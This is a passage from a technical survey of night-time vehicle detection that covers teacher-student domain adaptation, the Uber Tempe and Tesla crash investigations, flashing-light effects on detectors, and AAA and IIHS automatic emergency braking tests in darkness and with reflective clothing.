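2. The teacher starts as a copy of the student. After each training step, its internal numbers become 99.96% of their old values plus 0.04% of the student's, so it changes slowly.
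3. In the first phase, the teacher looks for objects in an unlabelled night image. It keeps only boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.8.
4. The software adds these boxes to the regions where the student itself suspects an object. The student labels every region on the combined list.
5. In the second phase, the teacher labels the same regions. Each of the student's answers now has a matching answer from the teacher, including in dark regions where the teacher is unsure.
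6. Training moves the student's answers towards the teacher's. The loss for each region is α · KL(student, teacher), where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and α is the teacher's highest confidence for that region. An uncertain answer therefore has some influence, but less than a confident one.

The student also trains on shrunken night images, initially at half size, while the teacher receives them at full size. Large cars that the teacher detects easily therefore help train the student to detect small ones.

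The table compares results on BDD100K night images. The first score seems to use an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the second is an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. FDA and ForkGAN are image translation methods.

| Training | First score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled day images only | 41.1 | 22.1 |
| Labelled night images only | 46.2 | 23.9 |
| Day images plus FDA translations | not reported | 22.6 |
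| Day images plus ForkGAN translations | not reported | 22.9 |
| Adaptive Teacher, an earlier teacher-student method | 38.5 | not reported |
| 2PCNet | 46.4 | 23.5 |

2PCNet closes the whole gap on the first score and about three-quarters of it on the stricter one, while ForkGAN closes a little under half. FDA made a small gain overall and its score for buses rose, but its score for trucks fell from 30.7 to 23.2.

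Adaptive Teacher did worse than no adaptation, as did two other teacher-student methods, which scored 34.6 and 36.2. A basic teacher and student without Kennerley and colleagues' additions scored 31.7. Matching the regions in the second phase raised this to 45.2, and artificial night effects and shrunken images added only 1.2 points more. Most of the benefit therefore came from limiting the teacher's mistakes, and training on unlabelled night images without such a safeguard can make detection worse.

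Kennerley and colleagues call the detector trained on labelled night images an upper bound, but 2PCNet did slightly better on the first score. This is possible because 2PCNet was trained on labelled day images, which the night detector was not. A detector trained on labelled day and night images would be a fairer upper bound, and might well score higher than either.

### Whether larger datasets close the gap

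An optimistic reading of these results is that detectors fail at night because they were trained on too few night images. If so, larger datasets and models pretrained on large, general image collections would solve the problem.

In Xu's experiment, 5,000 night images provided nearly three-quarters of the improvement that 20,000 did. 2PCNet used unlabelled images, which a fleet of cars can record every evening at little cost, and came close to the performance of a night-trained detector. About half of the training images for Koh and colleagues' classifier were taken outside daytime, and it performed no worse then than in daytime.

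A test on simulated streets also suggests that much of the failure comes from the unfamiliar look of night scenes, which more training can address. The simulator's night images lack the noise, blur and glare of real ones, so sensor problems play almost no part. Kennerley and colleagues still found that a day-trained detector scored 5.4 points below a night-trained one (41.6 against 47.0), about the same gap as on real photographs.

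General pre-training was not enough in these experiments. Kennerley and colleagues' detectors all started from a network trained on ImageNet, yet one still fell five points behind for lack of night images. The original YOLO11, trained on COCO, had a recall of only 0.246 on Yang and colleagues' night images. The mismatched categories may explain much of that, but Yang and colleagues also report that it missed vehicles in fairly good light and gave low scores to those it found.

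It is less clear whether more night images help a detector that already has plenty. Xu's scores level off at about 45%, but this may be the limit of a small detector with little training, and a larger one might continue to improve. The photon arithmetic is a reason to expect some limit, particularly for distant cars, which cover few pixels. 2PCNet's average precision was 41.7 for large objects and 9.1 for small ones. Small objects are hard to detect by day too, so darkness accounts for only part of that difference.

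Testing the claim properly would require training one detector on ample day and night images and reporting its day and night results separately, at a fixed detection threshold and for cars at similar distances. Neither Xu nor Kennerley and colleagues did this. Performing as well at night as a detector trained on night images is a lower standard than performing as well at night as by day.

None of these experiments tested a vision-language model either. Such a model has trained on far more pictures than BDD100K contains and might use the rest of the scene to recognise a pair of street lights, but it would still be limited by the light that reached the sensor. Combining several video frames may help more than a larger model in detecting a distant, unlit car, because each extra frame adds light.

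## Crashes at night and in glare, 2018 to 2026

Missing a car in a night photograph lowers a detector's test score. Whether a similar miss on the road causes a crash also depends on the vehicle's other sensors, the software that decides when to brake, and the driver. In several well-known crashes that look like camera failures in the dark, investigators have either found other causes or not established what the cameras contributed.

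### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, just before 10 pm, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system controlled the car, a modified Volvo, while a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The road had street lighting but no crosswalk at that point. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

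Besides cameras, the car had eight radars, which send out radio waves, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Both work in the dark. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later.

The system failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. It labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

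| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
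| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Software needs at least two positions to work out which way something is moving. Each new label left it with only one position, so it could not detect that the woman was walking towards the car's lane. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record more positions, it assigned her a goal suited to a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane.

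According to the NTSB, the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and its design did not account for jaywalkers. The system would have had this flaw in daylight too.

A classifier labelled cars as trucks in night scenes edited by Joshi and colleagues, an error that might make little difference to a braking system. But the Tempe crash shows that a wrong label can matter even after the sensors have located the object, because other software may use the label to predict how the object will move.

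A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would probably have let the car stop in time. The car was then about 50 metres away, travelling at 44.6 mph (72 km/h). The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. The car would have covered about 26 metres in that time and another 16 while coming to a stop, a total of 42 metres.

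The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed, so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake as hard as possible just to make a collision less severe.

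The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking (AEB) could detect pedestrians and brake without the driver when it predicted a collision. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, and the NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection.

Darkness may still have contributed. In video from the system's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The NTSB's timeline attributes every label to radar or lidar, so a clearer camera image might have helped the software settle on the right one, but the timeline doesn't establish this. Investigators who visited the street at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the video from a separate dashboard camera.

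The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB did not list darkness or a camera failure among them.

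Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which would have left the car ample room to stop. But this is the company's own estimate for a crash that its engineers had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle other pedestrians in unexpected places.

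### Teslas and parked emergency vehicles

In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Teslas that had struck stopped emergency vehicles while using the Autopilot driver-assistance system. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the investigation began with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) later counted 16 documented crashes of this kind.

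Regulators concentrated on the driver. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in the United States because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall with a software update that made visual alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had it.

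The recall did not explain why Autopilot failed to stop for a large vehicle parked in front of it. An inattentive driver and software that misses an obstacle can both contribute to the same crash, so finding that drivers were inattentive doesn't rule out a technical failure. Feldman and colleagues accept that distraction was a primary cause but propose a technical one as well.

### How flashing lights change a confidence score

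Feldman and colleagues' explanation is that flashing lights make a detector lose a car it had already found. They call this effect PaniCar, and first released the work as EpileptiCar. Light from the lamps scatters inside the camera lens and changes the car's colours in the image. As the lights flash, the detector's confidence score rises and falls, and may drop below the detection threshold.

To test this, they recorded a white Honda Civic with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The Honda carried red and blue emergency lights, which were off for 15 seconds and on for the next 15. They then ran four publicly available detectors on the video: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. With the lights off, the confidence scores for "car" stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those from YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN sometimes fell below 0.4. SSD scored the car 0.98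 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with a smartphone and with cameras from six other driver-assistance systems, five of them inexpensive dashboard products. SSD's score fell below 0.4 with these cameras too, so the effect did not depend on Tesla's camera.

The timing of the fluctuations is the best evidence that the lights caused them. The researchers used an optical sensor to measure a set of blue lights, whose brightness rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. The confidence scores of all four detectors fluctuated at the same rate when the lights were on, but not when they were off.

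Feldman and colleagues tested seven flashing patterns on each of two sets of lights, and how often Faster R-CNN missed the car depended on the set. With the blue lights, it still detected the car in about 90% of frames at a confidence threshold of 0.9, so the effect was small. With the red and blue lights, its confidence score for the car was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames.

Darkness made the problem worse. The researchers placed a phone five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta and recorded ten videos, 15 minutes apart, as daylight faded. With the emergency lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score fell from 0.95 in the brightest conditions to 0.59 in complete darkness. With the lights off, all four detectors' scores stayed high even in the dark. This suggests that flashing lights combined with darkness caused the drop, rather than darkness alone. The car was close and stationary, so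 the test does not show that detectors work well on dark roads generally.

A score of 0.59 would still count as a detection at a threshold of 0.5, so whether PaniCar makes a detector miss a car depends on the threshold as well as the lights. A lower threshold would reduce these misses, but the extra false detections could make a car brake unnecessarily.

Many driver-assistance systems track objects from frame to frame, which might fill brief gaps in detection. Feldman and colleagues tested three publicly available tracking programs and found that none made up for the missing detections.

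### A proposed fix

Feldman and colleagues tried four existing flare-removal methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, but cleaning the images before detection did not help much. Faster R-CNN's average confidence score for cars was 0.63 on the original frames and no higher than 0.59 after any of the four methods. Three of the methods also took more than 40 milliseconds per image, while a camera recording 30 frames a second produces a new image every 33 milliseconds.

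The researchers' own method, Caracetamol, processes each frame in two ways.

1. A network trained to remove the effects of emergency lights cleans the frame.
2. A copy of the detector, with extra training on images of such lights, looks for cars in the cleaned frame.
3. The original detector examines the original frame as usual, so that the system keeps everything it would have found before.
4. The software combines the two sets of detections.

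Few suitable photographs existed for the extra training, so the researchers added artificial red or blue flashes at random positions to about 27,500 night images from the Berkeley driving dataset. They tested the retrained model on real videos.

| Detector | Average confidence before | With cleaning and extra training | Share of scores above 0.5 before | With cleaning and extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
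| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 51% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.81 | 71% | 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.56 | 47% | 56% |

Extra training alone raised Faster R-CNN's average to 0.80, and cleaning the images as well added almost nothing. YOLOv3 needed both, as its average was 0.54 with extra training alone and 0.48 with cleaning alone.

YOLOv3's improvement also depends on the threshold. The altered detector gave far fewer very low scores, but the share of scores above 0.8 also fell, from 24% to 7%. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore benefit little from the altered detector, although running the original alongside it should preserve the detections the original already made.

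These measures cover only how confidently the detectors recognised cars, not how often the altered detectors report cars that aren't there. A manufacturer would need that figure before installing the fix, because training a detector to be confident around flashing lights could also make it report nonexistent cars beside a flashing shop sign.

### Whether flashing lights caused the crashes

Feldman and colleagues show that emergency lights can disrupt common detectors, but they do not claim to have shown that this caused the Tesla crashes. They recorded video through a Tesla camera but had neither footage from the 16 crashes nor access to Tesla's own detector, which may respond differently.

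They also point out that some Teslas of that period had radar. Flashing lights do not affect radio waves, so PaniCar cannot explain why the radar did not prompt those cars to stop.

Braking also depends on how long the software must detect an obstacle without interruption before it acts. If the detector lost the car at every flash, 1.3 times a second, no detection would last longer than 0.77 seconds. A system that required one second of continuous detection would then never brake, while one that required a quarter of a second might. Outsiders don't know which is closer to Tesla's design.

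When the researchers reported their findings to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency flashing lights under certain circumstances. The reply makes flare a more plausible explanation, but NHTSA named no manufacturer and did not identify flare as the cause. Tesla thanked the researchers and said that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws. That may be a fair description of the programme, but the flashing lights that ambulances and police cars use every night are not adversarial.

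Tesla could test the explanation by running its detector on recordings from just before the crashes and checking whether the confidence score fell in time with the lights. Researchers could also compare how often Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles that have their lights on and how often they hit ones that have them off, but they would first need to estimate how often Teslas pass each kind.

In a later crash, the driver's part is hard to separate from the software's. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the scene. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, switched on. Digital Trends cautions that investigators had not independently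 confirmed his account or established that poor visibility played any part.

If the driver's account is right, the driver-monitoring system also failed to keep him awake. Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a camera inside the car that monitors the driver's face and eyes. According to the owner's manual, this monitoring will not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Darkness could therefore weaken both the software's detection of the road and its monitoring of the driver, though there is no evidence yet that it did so in Fairfield.

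### Full Self-Driving in fog, dust and glare

NHTSA has investigated the effect of visibility more directly in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a driver must supervise at all times. FSD relies entirely on cameras because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. At that time, Tesla also introduced degradation detection, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is no longer clear enough and warn the driver.

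A detector needs such a function because it may report no car ahead both on an empty road and in blinding glare.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) after four crashes in reduced visibility. One killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that a 2021 Model Y hit the pedestrian and that the other three crashes involved Model 3s.

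NHTSA closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which lists nine crashes, including the fatal one. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the collision. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

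In those further crashes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead, and the degradation detection system either missed the poor visibility or warned the driver too late. An earlier warning might have given the driver time to brake, even if the detector still missed the vehicle.

Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Even in those three, it might not have prevented the crash, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver responds in time.

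On 18 March 2026, the day it closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA opened a more detailed investigation, engineering analysis EA26002. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about degradation detection both before and after the update. The agency had not yet learned when Tesla released the update or which cars had received it.

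NHTSA is investigating these concerns and has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect. 3.2 million is the number of vehicles under investigation, not the number known to have failed.

Nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate from these nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. There is also no published figure for how far people have driven with FSD in fog, dust or glare. If those conditions make up a tiny share of all driving, nine crashes could mean a high rate even among so many vehicles.

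### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA asked for the monthly distance driven with FSD and other driving modes, but not for a breakdown by visibility. It could therefore use these distances to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but not for FSD in fog or glare.

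The letter defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle "cannot clear", such as airborne dust or a light source that stops the system recognising objects. A note adds that a car may be able to handle ordinary darkness with its headlights and general rain with its wipers. The investigation is therefore mainly about glare, fog and dust, and the nine crashes aren't good evidence of how FSD performs at night. But the note doesn't establish that headlights solve the problem. The detectors that Kennerley and colleagues tested did worse at night when their training included no night images, even though the cars that recorded the photographs would normally have had their headlights on.

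In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on safety. A silent yellow alert is presumably easier to miss, particularly for a driver who is looking away, but Tesla may have made the change because drivers can learn to ignore frequent loud warnings.

NHTSA also asks for the numbers needed to judge degradation detection as a classifier: how often it correctly recognised poor visibility, missed it or raised a false alarm, and what threshold Tesla used. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. Uber faced the same kind of trade-off when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

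In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. The phrase seems to mean that the software uses the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image. This could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from a pixel that received more light than it could record. NHTSA asks Tesla for a technical description of the capability, test results and a list of the cars that have it.

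The letter also quotes public statements and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post saying that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla said that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. Drivers who believe such statements have less reason to take over when visibility worsens, so a timely warning matters more.

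Tesla had already given NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and asks for the emails, tests and reports behind it. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but it doesn't show whether the document was about these conditions or what it concluded.

Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the March decision, Transport Topics reported. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but no recall seems to have followed by late November 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a final finding.

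On 21 November 2026, Tesla announced version 15 of FSD, with what it called "25x better handling of safety critical cases". According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the figure refers to the rate of critical interventions. The number is Tesla's own and isn't specific to fog, glare or darkness. According to the notes, the monitoring camera also works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but monitoring is less strict in the faster driving modes.

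## Track tests of automatic braking in the dark, 2019 to 2026

In a track test, a car approaches a dummy on a closed road, the driver does not brake, and instruments record whether automatic emergency braking (AEB) stops the car. This largely removes driver error, which is hard to separate from software failure after a crash like the one in Fairfield. Unlike a benchmark of night photographs, a track test also covers the whole system, from the camera to the brakes.

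### How a track test works

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motor clubs, describes a night test in detail in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025).

1. About an hour after sunset, a driver brings the car to 40 km/h (25 mph) on a straight, dry road. The low-beam headlights are on and there is no street lighting.
2. A robotic platform moves an adult dummy across the car's path at 5 km/h, a walking pace. The timing ensures that the car will hit the dummy if nothing slows it down.
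3. The driver keeps pressing the accelerator until the car gives a collision warning, then releases it within half a second. The driver doesn't brake or steer.
4. Instruments record when the car warns and brakes, and either the speed at impact or the smallest gap between car and dummy.
5. The team repeats the test until it has at least five valid runs. A run doesn't count if, for example, the car's speed is off by more than 1.6 km/h.

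The dummy starts moving about 3.6 seconds before the planned impact, when the car is 40 metres away. The distance that a car needs to stop is

d = v² / 2a,

where v is its speed and a is how hard it brakes. At 40 km/h and 9.8 m/s², which is close to the hardest braking in most of AAA's runs, this comes to 6.3 metres. Any later and the car can only reduce the force of the collision. One car that began braking 5.9 metres away hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h.

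Testers repeat each run because the same car may stop once and fail to react the next time. Even five runs are few, because a system that stops the car only 55% of the time would still stop it five times out of five in about one in 20 sets of runs (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

### Four sedans in 2019

AAA (2019) first ran this night test on the 2019 Chevrolet Malibu, Honda Accord, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. Each car approached the adult dummy four times. In all 16 runs, the car hit the dummy without giving a warning or braking. If the cars reacted one time in six on average, the chance of 16 failures in a row would be about 5%.

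Darkness was probably the main cause, but this test didn't isolate it, because AAA ran its daytime tests at 20 and 30 mph instead of the 25 mph it used at night, and speed greatly affected the results. By day, the cars avoided the crossing adult in 40% of runs at 20 mph, but most of them failed at 30 mph.

The cars behind the 40% figure also performed very differently, as the run-by-run results in AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) show. At 20 mph, the Camry avoided the dummy in all five runs and the Accord in three, while the other two cars hit it every time. At 30 mph, the Camry was among the worst, failing to react at all in its only run, while the Accord avoided the dummy in two runs out of five.

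The cars' ranking also changed with a different dummy. In tests at 20 mph with a child dummy running out from between parked cars, the Accord avoided the dummy in two of five runs. The Camry never reacted, although it had done best of the four cars in the first test.

The Malibu's manual warned that the automatic braking system might not detect pedestrians at night, and the Camry's manual gave a similar warning.

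### Crashes on lit and unlit roads

In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) used police reports to estimate how many crashes the systems prevent on real roads, which a track test can't measure. She did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The first of her two methods compared pedestrian crashes per insured year for cars of the same model with and without the system.

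The second method compared pedestrian crashes with crashes of a kind that the system can't affect, which serve as a rough measure of how much each group of cars was on the road. If P is the number of pedestrian crashes and C the number of these other crashes, the comparison is

(P with AEB / C with AEB) ÷ (P without AEB / C without AEB).

With invented numbers, suppose cars with AEB had 68 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 other crashes, and cars without it had 100. The odds ratio is 0.68, so the odds of a pedestrian crash are 32% lower with AEB.

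IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) covers nearly 1,500 crashes. Cars with the system had pedestrian crash rates 27% lower than cars without it, and rates of pedestrian crashes with injuries were 30% lower. Nearly 650 of the crash records also included details of the lighting and the road. With the system, the odds of a pedestrian crash were 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower under artificial lighting at dawn, dusk or night, but no different on unlit roads at night.

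The overall figure of 27% is correct, but the system helps least at night, when about three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen. A classifier can likewise have good average accuracy but poor accuracy at night.

Darkness may not explain the whole result. Cicchino also found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, and unlit roads are probably faster on average than lit ones. But in AAA's night track test the cars failed at only 25 mph, so speed alone is unlikely to explain the result. Only some of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, so the study could also have missed a modest benefit there.

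### Night ratings and newer cars

IIHS had itself encouraged manufacturers to concentrate on daylight. Its first pedestrian ratings, published in *New ratings address pedestrian crashes* (2019), were based only on daytime tests. Nine of 11 small SUVs earned one of the top two grades, "superior" or "advanced". Within two years, the share of models that offered pedestrian AEB rose from three in five to nearly nine in ten, and almost half of the tested systems were rated superior.

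To prepare a night rating, IIHS then ran the same tests on eight small SUVs in full darkness. Among the seven that didn't rely on radar alone, performance typically fell from superior by day to advanced with high beams and basic with low beams. The Volvo XC40 had been rated superior by day in 2019, but the same model year was one of the two worst at night with low beams.

Neither radar nor good headlights reliably made cars brake well in the dark. The radar-only Volkswagen Taos did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daytime result was the worst of the eight cars. The two best cars at night combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two that had only cameras. The two cars that did worst with low beams both had headlights rated good, and the Toyota C-HR came first even when fitted with poor ones. Performance in the dark therefore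 seems to depend a lot on how well the software uses the sensor data.

IIHS planned its first official night ratings for later in 2022, and its ratings now emphasise performance at night. AAA repeated its own test in 2025 with the same four models, which gives some idea of how the cars changed. All were from 2025 except the Accord, which was from 2024. This time AAA also tested by day at the same speed.

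| Car | Avoided the dummy at night, 2019 | At night, 2025 | By day, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Overall, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night runs, up from none. The Accord and the Malibu still hit it in most night runs, though they avoided it in every daytime run. Speed was held constant, so darkness clearly caused the difference. The results can't show how much of the overall improvement came from the ratings, since cameras and software were getting better anyway.

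The Model 3 did slightly better at night than by day, apparently because of the test procedure. When the driver released the accelerator after the warning, the car slowed through regenerative braking, in which the electric motor recovers energy from the wheels. By day its AEB never activated. Regenerative braking was enough to avoid the dummy in three of the five daytime runs, but in the other two the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. AAA nevertheless describes regenerative braking as sufficient by day.

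The number of collisions avoided also does not show how narrowly some cars avoided them. At night the Camry began braking about 13 metres from the dummy and stopped at least 1.4 metres short. The Model 3 began about 3 metres away, when it had already slowed to roughly 30 km/h, and stopped less than half a metre short. On a wet road where it could brake only at 0.6 g, it would need about six metres to stop from that speed, so braking from the same point would have been too late.

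### Reflective clothing in the 2025 IIHS study

In these tests the dummy wore ordinary, non-reflective clothes. People who walk or work beside roads at night are told to wear brighter ones. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) examined for IIHS whether brighter clothes help AEB as well as human drivers.

They tested three 2023 SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph while an adult dummy crossed from one side or the other. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

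- black clothing;
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket;
- black clothing with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and major joints;
- white clothing.

The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux, and the US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20. With two crossing directions, this made 24 combinations, all with low beams. Two more combinations tested black clothing with high beams on the unlit road. The researchers ran each combination up to three times, stopping after two runs if a car clearly failed or succeeded in both.

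IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists how much each car slowed on average before reaching the dummy. A figure of 100% means the car stopped in time in every run.

| Clothing | Crosswalk lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| Black | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
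| Reflective jacket | None | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Reflective strips | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| White | None | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| White | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Black, with high beams | None | 40% | 68% | 100% |

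The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the CX-5 in 88% of its 59. The Forester hit it once in 53 runs. Slowing down still reduces the risk of serious injury when the car doesn't stop. The CX-5's 30% speed reduction for black clothing on the unlit road lowered the average impact speed from 25 mph to about 17 mph. AAA puts a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death at 18% in an impact at 20 mph and 47% at 30 mph.

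Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for the dummy wearing the strips, under any lighting. At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% for the dummy in plain black, so adding the strips removed that response.

The other differences are less certain. The CR-V slowed by 95% for white clothing at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux, and it is hard to see why more light would make a pale figure harder to detect. Each percentage comes from at most six runs, so chance is a reasonable explanation. Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests because they had so few vehicles and the cars behaved so differently.

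The Forester failed in only one of 53 runs, an excellent record, but that failure was probably worse than IIHS suggests. IIHS says that the car slowed by more than 80% in that run, but 82% is the average for all runs with strips at 10 lux. The total of 53 runs implies that there were five of these. The Forester stopped in the other four, so for the average to be 82%, it must have slowed by only about 10% in the run it failed.

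IIHS had rated the CR-V "advanced" and the Forester "superior" in its night tests. The dummies in those tests wore black shirts and blue trousers, so the tests couldn't reveal a problem with reflective clothing.

### Why reflective strips help people but not some cars

Retroreflective strips send light back towards its source, so they look bright to a driver, who sits close to the car's headlights. When somebody walks, strips at the knees, ankles and wrists move in a pattern that people quickly recognise as a human being, even if they can't see the body. Researchers call this the perception of biological motion.

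A camera behind the windscreen also receives the reflected light, so a shortage of light doesn't explain the failure. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have processed the strips as separate pieces rather than as one person. A detector trained to recognise whole people may give a low confidence score to bright bars on a dark background. This is plausible but untested, because outsiders can't inspect the scores in these cars. Glare from the strips might also have hidden the rest of the dummy. Dressing the dummy in strips of plain white cloth would help separate the two explanations, because the cloth would make the same pattern with less glare.

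Kidd and Spivey also suspect that the tests may encourage manufacturers to design software around one kind of dummy, because testing organisations use dummies that meet a common specification. This would be a form of distribution shift, in which the software works on the dummy used in development but fails on a person dressed differently.

Their strips were on black clothing, while road workers normally wear strips on bright fluorescent material that makes the whole body stand out. In 2025, AAA tested such an outfit, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips that meet the top US standard for high-visibility clothing. It didn't worsen the results in daylight. At night, the Camry avoided the dummy in all five runs, as it had with ordinary clothes. The Model 3 avoided it in five runs, up from four, and the Malibu in three, up from one. The Accord had braked in three of five runs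 with ordinary clothes, but it gave no warning and didn't brake in any run with the high-visibility outfit.

Averaged over the four cars, high-visibility clothing looks slightly helpful at night, with 13 collisions avoided in 20 runs instead of 12. But it didn't help a road worker in front of the Accord, which reacted three times without the clothing and never with it. This could be chance, which would produce a drop that large about one time in 12. The CR-V, another Honda, also didn't react to reflective strips, which makes the Accord's result more convincing. By day, the Accord stopped every time for the same outfit, which suggests that the reflection of the headlights matters more than the colour or cut of the clothes.

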